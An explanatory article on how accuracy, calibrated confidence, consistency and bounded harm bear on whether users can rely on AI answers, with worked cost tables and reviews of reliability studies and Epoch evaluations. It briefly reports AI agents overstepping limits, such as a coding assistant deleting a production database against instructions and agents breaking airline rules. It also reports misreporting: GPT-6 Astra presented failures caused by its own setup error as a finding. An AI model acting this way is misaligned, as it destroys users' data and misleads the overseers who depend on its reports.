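# Accuracy and trustworthiness in deployed AI systems, and how users can judge when to rely on an answer

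## What accuracy, trust and trustworthiness mean

Accuracy and trustworthiness are two standards by which people judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems in everyday use, from chatbots and search assistants to tools that advise doctors. Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are right, averaged over a set of tasks, and anyone with an answer key can measure it. Trustworthiness is whatever in a system, or in the people who run it, justifies trusting it. It is harder to define, and researchers disagree about what it consists of. The disagreement matters in practice because users must decide whether to act on a particular answer, and they can't tell from average accuracy whether that answer is right.

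### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each give 1,000 answers and get 900 right, so both are 90% accurate. The first gives no sign of which answers are wrong. The second flags 150 answers as doubtful, of which 90 are wrong and 60 are right. Its 850 unflagged answers therefore contain only ten errors and are 98.8% accurate.

Let an error that the user acts on cost $100. A check costs $5 and always finds the error if there is one.

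| What the user does | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain system, accepts everything | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Plain system, checks everything | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Flagging system, checks flagged answers only | $750 | $1,000 | $1,750 |

The saving comes from knowing which answers to check. A user of the plain system could also pay for 150 checks, but would have to choose the answers at random. That would catch about 15 errors, and the total cost to the user would be $9,250.

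The value of the flags depends on how much a check and an error cost. A check is worthwhile when the expected loss from an answer is more than $5. If an error costs $100, an answer from the plain system has a 10% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of $10, so the user should check it. With the flagging system, the expected loss is $60 for a flagged answer and a little over $1 for an unflagged one. If an error costs $1,000, even an unflagged answer has an expected loss of nearly $12, so a careful user checks every answer from both systems and the flags save nothing. The flags are also useless if an error costs $5, because then no answer is worth checking. With these numbers, the flags change what a sensible user does only when an error costs between about $8 and $425.

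In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or changing bookings. They observe that an accuracy score cannot show whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but they would not accept it running unattended.

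### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that a system will do well in a situation where its failure could harm the user. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's answer. Lee and See (2004) drew this distinction in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery, because some researchers used "trust" for a belief, some for an intention and some for an action. They argued that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

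A person may also put little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. One user of the plain system might think it excellent, while another doubts it but has a deadline in an hour. If both accept all 1,000 answers, a count of accepted answers would not show that their trust differs, and a questionnaire about trust would not show that they behave identically. A careful experiment therefore records trust and reliance separately. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, for instance, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked participants how accurate they thought an AI system was, and also recorded whether they accepted its output or acted on their own.

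In an essay, Mitja Kara describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a normative property, meaning that a person, institution or technology is trustworthy if it meets criteria that justify trusting it. People may trust a system that does not deserve it, or fail to trust one that does.

Checking means testing an answer against evidence other than the answer itself, such as by looking up the cited regulation, running the code or redoing the sum. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is weaker, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which classified users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots, does count such requests as checking. The study could use only what was in the chat records, which don't show whether a user opened a source or searched elsewhere.

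### Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust

Many systems can attach a degree of confidence to an answer, as a percentage or in words. That confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibrated confidence does not always help users decide which answers to check. The plain system gets 900 of its 1,000 answers right, so its confidence would be perfectly calibrated if it printed "90% confident" beside every answer, but right and wrong answers would carry the same label. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the same example with a constant 60%.

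The plain system lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The flagging system scores about 0.92, but in the published results that Yona and colleagues reviewed, language models answering factual questions mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85. If the 150 flags had caught only 57 of the 100 errors, the score would be about 0.73 and the system would cost the user $5,050, slightly more than checking every answer. Flagging more answers might recover some of the saving, but the large saving in the example depends on unusually good flags.

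The system still leaves ten errors unflagged. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for such confident errors, which are wrong answers presented with high confidence. They treat a suitably hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis for the user to consider. The system could also abstain, which means declining to answer when the chance of error is too high. If it withheld all 150 doubtful answers, the user would not see 90 of the errors but would also lose 60 right answers.

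A user's trust is calibrated when it is high where the system does well and low where it does badly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that a system's confidence can be informative even when its users' judgments are not. They measured the models' confidence from the internal probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's written explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. On the 0.5-to-1 scale, the models' confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. The models' ordinary explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their confidence. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

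Showing users a confidence percentage may not tell them when to rely on an answer, because people disagree about what the percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI tools about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the portion of the response that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the response followed its source. One participant used confidence to decide how much research to do themselves, much as in the worked example. Another thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, which would make a check unnecessary. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common each interpretation is, but they suggest that a figure can be calibrated in one sense and still mislead a reader who takes it in another.

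### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Suppose that a user of the flagging system skips the checks, accepts every unflagged answer and rejects every flagged one. The 1,000 answers then fall out like this:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance (840) | Underreliance (60) |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance (10) | Appropriate rejection (90) |

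Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. Underreliance is rejecting a right answer that would have improved the decision. The last condition matters because the user may already have had the right answer. In ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers looked only at the advice and the final decision. In ten others, they also considered what the participant had thought beforehand. Researchers learn little about a person's judgement when someone who was already right agrees with a right answer. They learn more when someone starts out wrong and switches to the system's right answer, or starts out right and holds firm against a wrong one. To observe these cases, they have to ask for a decision before showing the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments.

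Accepting an incorrect answer can do more harm than rejecting a correct one, as *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues in the case of community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped, but a worker who accepts an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose. This argument is persuasive if those other sources are reliable. If they are poor, or the worker has nobody to ask, rejecting a correct answer can do as much harm as accepting an incorrect one.

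The table is also somewhat unfair because it classifies decisions with hindsight. Under its definitions, a user who accepts one of the ten wrong unflagged answers is overrelying. But accepting it was the correct decision, because the answer had a 98.8% chance of being right and a check would have cost more than it was expected to save. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition on similar grounds in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. By their definition, a person overrelies if, in cases where the person and the system disagree, the person follows the system more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. This lets them distinguish losses caused by relying too much or too little overall from losses caused by relying on the wrong answers. The user who checks 150 answers at random and the user who checks 150 flagged answers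 accept the same number unchecked, so the $7,500 difference between their bills comes entirely from which answers they check.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the two standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Experiments mostly grade by outcome, which is practical because the experimenter knows the right answers but can seldom reconstruct what a participant had reason to believe. A rate of overreliance therefore does not by itself prove that anyone decided badly.

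### Matching trust to capability

The idea that trust should match what a system can do comes from the study of automation, where both too much and too little trust caused problems long before language models. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had named these failures misuse and disuse in 1997, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats them as the forerunners of overreliance and underreliance.

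Lee and See linked the failures to trust. Trust that exceeds a system's capability leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. They used three terms to describe how well trust matches capability. Calibration is whether the level of trust fits the system's capability. Resolution is whether trust changes as much as capability does. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the system as a whole. A user who puts 90% trust in every answer from the flagging system is well calibrated on average but has no resolution.

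Specificity is hard to achieve with a chatbot, which handles very different tasks through one text box. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed at a different level for each task. When a participant's estimate of the system's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable, since a system that is good at one task is often good at another, but it can also lead people to trust a doubtful itinerary because the system did well at grammar.

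Lee and See also identified three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: performance (what the automation does and how dependably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An accuracy score describes only performance, and people disagree about what else a user of a deployed AI system needs to know.

One view is that a sufficiently accurate AI system deserves trust because its errors are too rare to matter. A second view, which Rabanser and colleagues represent, also requires the system to be consistent, giving the same result when a task is repeated, and to warn of likely errors. A third, which builds on Fok and Weld, makes trust depend on whether the user can check the answer. A fourth draws on philosophers' distinction between trusting something and merely relying on it, and makes trust depend on the people and institutions who must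 answer for the system when it fails.

They disagree about whether one wrong answer damages later trust more than good average accuracy can repair, and whether reliance follows accuracy when nobody tells users which answers were right. They also disagree about whether people who could check an answer do so and catch the errors, and whether any signal or habit can help a user judge a particular answer. Experiments and records of use can help answer these questions.

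## The view that enough accuracy makes a system trustworthy

The simplest ground for trusting an AI system is its record. If it has been right often enough on a certain kind of task, a user has good reason to act on its next answer, even if nobody can explain how it reached that answer. People already judge many other things by their record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, because they had evidence that it helped. They have long prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for the same reason, although its mechanism is uncertain.

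### A record of being right

Medicine also offers reasons to value a track record more than an explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made recurrence less likely. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers also gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting the supplements to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who weren't. Both treatments had a plausible explanation, but patients would have done better with an unexplained treatment that had passed its trials. Doctors' own judgements often rest on associations that they can't fully explain, so an AI system is not unusual in being opaque.

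Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a philosophical version of this argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* A black box is a system whose inner workings people cannot follow. The usual remedy is to add a second program that explains the first, for example by highlighting the parts of a skin image that led to a diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma object that the doctor then has to trust the second program, which is opaque too. They start instead from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. In their example, a system called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff have good reason to believe that a dose is right if the system usually gets doses right, even if they can't follow the calculation.

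The staff still need some way of knowing that dose-AI is usually right. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis looks at whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how someone built it.
- A history of implementations records where such systems have succeeded and failed.
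- Expert knowledge brings in the assessments of specialists.

They would also count transparency as an indicator, although they don't think it is sufficient on its own. Someone who trusts dose-AI just because it scored 96% on a test set is using only part of one indicator.

Durán and Jongsma also accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a system correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they discuss this gap between belief and action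 first. The gap is real, but it also exists for transparent systems, because the two doctors would still disagree if they could see exactly how the risk was calculated.

### What it costs to demand more

Suppose a system errs in 4% of cases and the person who would replace it errs in 10%. Replacing the system would add an average of six errors per 100 decisions, or 300 a year at a clinic that makes 5,000 such decisions annually. Anyone who would reject the system because it cannot explain itself needs to explain what benefit to patients would justify the additional errors. In some experiments, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake also increased their expected errors by going back to a less accurate human forecaster.

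This argument is comparative, so it favours AI only where AI is more accurate. If the person errs in 3% of cases, it favours the person. It is also an argument against abandoning the system, which most demands for something beyond accuracy don't require. A hospital might insist on a simpler model that its doctors can follow. If that model errs in 5% of cases instead of 4%, it makes one more error per hundred cases, but the doctors may catch more than one because they understand the model. The hospital might also keep the system with the 4% error rate and have a doctor review its output.

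*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the published arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but no equally compelling one against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Unlike Durán and Jongsma, Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to mean a group of properties that average accuracy does not measure: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, handles small changes in wording or conditions, detects when it is likely to fail, and limits the harm from its failures. A defender of the accuracy view can reply that these concerns are temporary, because a sufficiently capable system will have all of these properties.

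In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic of this reply. A system that is always right is consistent, because it always succeeds, and it is calibrated if it states 100% confidence every time. It is also fair in the sense that no group of users gets a higher error rate than another. But they think the point hardly matters in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Below perfection, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, developers can fix the failures or keep the agent off those tasks, but they can't do this if the failing tasks change on every run. An agent can also score highly on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and do much worse after a slight change to the input. Across the 15 models they measured, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

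How accurate a system must be depends on what its errors cost. In the earlier example, a check cost $5 and always found the error. The table below extends that example to more accurate systems, with and without perfect warnings, which flag every wrong answer and no right ones. Without warnings, the user either accepts every answer or checks every answer, whichever costs less.

| Accuracy | Cost of one error | Cheapest policy without warnings, per 1,000 answers | Cost with perfect warnings | Saving |
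|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $5,000 (check everything) | $500 | $4,500 |
| 99% | $100 | $1,000 (accept everything) | $50 | $950 |
| 99.9% | $100 | $100 (accept everything) | $5 | $95 |
| 99.9% | $10,000 | $5,000 (check everything) | $5 | $4,995 |

How accurate a system must be before warnings become redundant depends on what its errors cost. If an error costs $100, warnings become redundant well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 99.9% accuracy, even perfect warnings save less than ten cents per answer, and real warnings would save less. If an error costs $10,000, warnings are worth more at 99.9% accuracy than they are at 90% accuracy with $100 errors.

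Rabanser and colleagues also expect imperfect accuracy to persist because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This argument is weaker, because a company that uses an agent to process refunds won't find them harder to process every year. On a fixed and fairly simple task, accuracy could rise until the other properties hardly matter, although people may respond by giving the agent harder work.

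### Which cases the average covers

An average is weak evidence about a single case if the case differs from those that went into the average. It can even mislead someone who is comparing a system with a person. Suppose a clinic sends mostly easy cases to the system and mostly hard ones to a specialist:

| | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Cases handled, per 100 | Overall error rate |
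|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 3% | 13% | 90 easy, 10 hard | 4% |
| Specialist | 2% | 12% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 10% |

The error rates are the same as before, but the specialist is better at both kinds of case. If the specialist took over the system's caseload, the clinic would make one fewer error per hundred decisions, and the six extra errors would never appear.

Rankings of AI models shift with the mix of tasks in the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A programmer who chose by the overall figure would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score. Epoch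 AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

Trustworthiness also depends on whether a system's accuracy was measured on the question its users need answered. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. The network's ranking was correct for patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who could do without intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger.

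The best answer to all of these examples is to measure accuracy more carefully. The clinic should test the system and the specialist on the same cases and report easy and hard ones separately. The hospital should use a system only for the decision on which someone has tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. I see no reason in these examples to give up on track records, but narrower records contain fewer cases. If a system makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, its true error rate is probably between about 3% and 5%. If it makes two errors in the 50 cases most like the current patient's, the observed rate is also 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. At some point the user has to choose between a large record of loosely similar cases and a small record of close ones.

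### Errors that do unequal harm

Two systems with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. In an accuracy score, such a deletion counts as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted reply. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it in could make it hard to notice an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

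Harm can also fall unequally on different people. Suppose the system with the 4% error rate is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of them from a group that was rare in its training data. It makes 18 errors on the other 900 patients (2%) and 22 errors on the 100 (22%). The person errs on 10% of both groups. The system makes far fewer errors overall, 40 against 100, but it is more than twice as likely as the person to make an error on a patient in the smaller group.

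The accuracy view can account for this case, because the remedy again comes from measuring accuracy in more detail. If the hospital uses the system for the 900 patients and the person for the 100, it can expect 28 errors, fewer than with either alone. The hospital can only do this if someone has thought to measure accuracy separately for the group of 100.

Adjusting for severity means considering how much harm errors do as well as how many there are. If the system errs 4% of the time and the person 10%, the system remains the better choice unless its average error does more than two and a half times as much harm as the person's. A defender of the view can accept this and ask for a record of low harm.

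For rare disasters, however, such a record takes a very long time to build. After a run of cases without a disaster, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about three divided by the number of cases. Showing that a system causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 uses without one. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that from the record alone would take about three billion hours without one. Aviation engineers also model how an aircraft can fail, which requires some understanding of how it works. The comparison with aspirin is weakest here, since a trial can show that a drug relieves pain long before it can rule out a very rare side effect.

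### From test scores to work

Most users don't have a record of a system's performance on their own work, so they rely on published test scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why those scores may not predict performance on that work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models, without comparing the models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model specifically for the test.

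Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. The two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra didn't give the models it was testing enough room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

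In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models that Epoch tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's benchmark index, so the highest scores on the index did not guarantee acceptable work.

Both rounds reflect one employer's tasks and idea of good work. With few tasks, a single result can also move the average a lot. In October's set of 11, a model that scored zero instead of full marks on one task would lose nine points. An average over many more tasks can still hide a weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect advanced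 AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. So a result on realistic tasks may not carry over to another workplace. Durán and Jongsma make the same point about Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

A defender of the accuracy view can answer that users should test a system on the work they want it to do. Epoch's experience gives this answer some support. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Its staff could do this without knowing how the model makes charts, but they needed a task that comes up often and a way to tell whether the result was acceptable. A user who asks a chatbot about an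 unfamiliar legal problem may lack both.

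## The view that a system must be consistent and signal its likely errors

Someone with an unfamiliar legal problem usually can't test the chatbot on similar problems first. They could still get some idea of whether to rely on its answer by asking the same question twice and comparing the responses, or from a warning that this answer is less certain than most. Some researchers think a system deserves trust only if it answers consistently and signals when it is likely to be wrong.

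Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure the four properties that they group under reliability. They studied how engineers judge the reliability of aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and railway signals, and found the same four concerns under different names.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm

An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it repeats a task under the same conditions. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request on only three of five attempts. Two customers in identical circumstances could then get different decisions, which would be unfair to one of them and might expose the airline to a lawsuit. An agent can also reach the same result by different steps each time, which makes its work hard to audit. One run can also cost fifty times as much as the next.

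Robustness is whether an agent stays accurate when something changes that shouldn't matter. A search service might time out, a database might list the same fields in a different order, or a customer might write "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning". For each kind of change, Rabanser and colleagues divide the agent's accuracy after the change by its accuracy before it, and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when customers rephrase their requests scores 0.75.

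Predictability is whether the agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail. It depends on both calibration and discrimination.

The last dimension is bounded harm, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety. They measure how often an agent breaks a rule, whether or not anyone is harmed, and how serious the breaches are. An airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller knows the booking number has broken a rule, even if the caller turns out to own the booking. A minor breach has a weight of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a breach by the average weight of those breaches and subtract the result from 1.

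The choice of weights can produce odd rankings. An agent that commits a minor breach on 5% of its tasks scores 0.9875, while one that commits a severe breach on 1% scores 0.99 and so ranks as slightly safer. Few companies would consider the second agent safer if the severe breach were the loss of their customer records. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the breaches by severity, and that breakdown is a better starting point than the score for anyone choosing an agent for serious work.

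### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

To measure the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed. The squared term is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. C is the average over all tasks.

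Suppose a steady agent always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth. An erratic agent solves every task in four runs out of five. Both succeed in 80% of runs, but the steady agent has a consistency of 1, and the erratic agent has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. If the erratic agent's failures are independent of each other, the two agents compare as follows:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
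|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all runs | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance that a randomly chosen task succeeds five times in a row | 80% | 33% |
| Chance that it succeeds at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

The erratic agent is better if someone can tell when it has succeeded. A programmer with good automatic tests could rerun it until the code passed, and would almost always have working code within five runs. The steady agent would keep failing on the fifth task however often the programmer reran it. Even without a test, a user with a factual question could ask the erratic agent five times and take the most common answer, which would be right at least 94% of the time. Neither method helps with an agent that issues refunds or deletes files, because the first run takes effect. Consistency therefore matters most when an agent acts immediately and without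 review.

A high consistency score does not mean that an agent performs well, since one that fails every task also scores 1. The score is also not fully separate from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs can't score below 0.36, and one that succeeds in 95% can't score below 0.81, so a rise in consistency may come partly from a rise in accuracy.

Using few runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would succeed every time on some tasks by luck, and its measured consistency would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The version of the paper that Rabanser and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so it is the better one to use for comparing published figures.

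### Measuring whether confidence is informative

To measure calibration, researchers sort an agent's answers into groups with similar confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

E = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nᵢ is the number in group i, aᵢ is the share of them that are right, and cᵢ is their average confidence. If an agent gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 55 right, E is 0.35. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 − E, so a higher score is better.

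The discrimination score is the one used earlier for the flagging system. With R right answers and W wrong ones, it is

D = (H + ½K) / (R × W)

where H is the number of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence and K is the number of ties.

The Brier score combines the two. It uses the squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in each answer and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rabanser and colleagues again subtract from 1:

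B = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The table below applies all three measures to agents that are each right 80% of the time but express their confidence differently.

| Confidence the agent states | Calibration (1 − E) | Discrimination (D) | Brier (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on every answer | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 60% on right answers, 40% on wrong ones | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
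| 95% on right answers, 30% on wrong ones | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If two agents are each right 80% of the time, one that always states 80% confidence gets the same Brier score as one that states 60% on right answers and 40% on wrong ones. But only the second agent's confidence levels show which answers to check, once the user has learned what they mean. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for predictability when they calculate an agent's overall reliability, so the two agents would get equal credit for predictability.

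The Brier score also rises with accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer scores about 0.95, even though its confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A user who wants to know whether an agent's warnings are useful can check the discrimination score, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately.

### Fifteen models over two years

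Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are older than the current leaders. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers. The researchers dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in them, leaving 26.

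Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random choice of words that normally makes its answers vary. They then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write five paraphrases of each task with the typos and abbreviations of real users. They also made tool calls fail at random with a probability of 20% and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken rules.

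Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

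Most models handled tool failures and altered formats well, yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. This contrast is less surprising given that the test of tool failures was fairly gentle. In the published procedure, a failed call gets up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one failure in ten remains after all three, so about 2% of an agent's calls fail permanently.

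Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Still, every agent was badly overconfident on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models improved modestly. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. So on GAIA, the models' confidence became a better guide to their overall success rate, but not to which tasks they would fail.

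Rabanser and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each agent declined the tasks it was least confident about. If confidence predicts success, accuracy on the remaining tasks should rise. On GAIA, it rose modestly for most models. On τ-bench, most agents would have done about as well by declining tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

The τ-bench result is based on few failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of 26 tasks fails about five in each run, which is little evidence of how its confidence differs between success and failure. Faulty answer keys can also distort these measures, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty tasks, measured calibration improved for almost all agents.

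The results for harm were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, and severe breaches were rare. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds.

These results cover two benchmarks, with one agent design on each. The researchers got the confidence ratings by asking the agents, and such ratings may be less informative than the internal probabilities that some researchers use. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because most customers of these companies can't see the internal probabilities, so the results show what warnings an ordinary business could get.

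Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also require anyone who calls an AI system reliable to say what counts as a failure, describe the conditions in which the system will work, and give evidence for that exact system. If the operator changes the model, the instructions or a tool, the old evidence may no longer hold, and someone has to repeat the affected tests.

Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think it's too early to apply this definition to agents, because an agent may meet almost any web page or request and people disagree about what counts as a failure. This is a fair point about general-purpose assistants, but an airline's refund agent has a much narrower job, with written rules about who gets a refund, so the airline could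 define failure and measure how often it occurs.

### Why models guess

A system that recognises it is likely to fail can abstain. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system finds that it lacks support for an answer and either declines or passes the question to a person. Most benchmarks count abstaining as a failure, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models still make confident errors.

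When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement was a good warning, but someone who asked only once would not have seen it.

Some errors of this kind begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong after this stage is at least about as large as the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished product can still avoid such errors. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and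 replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

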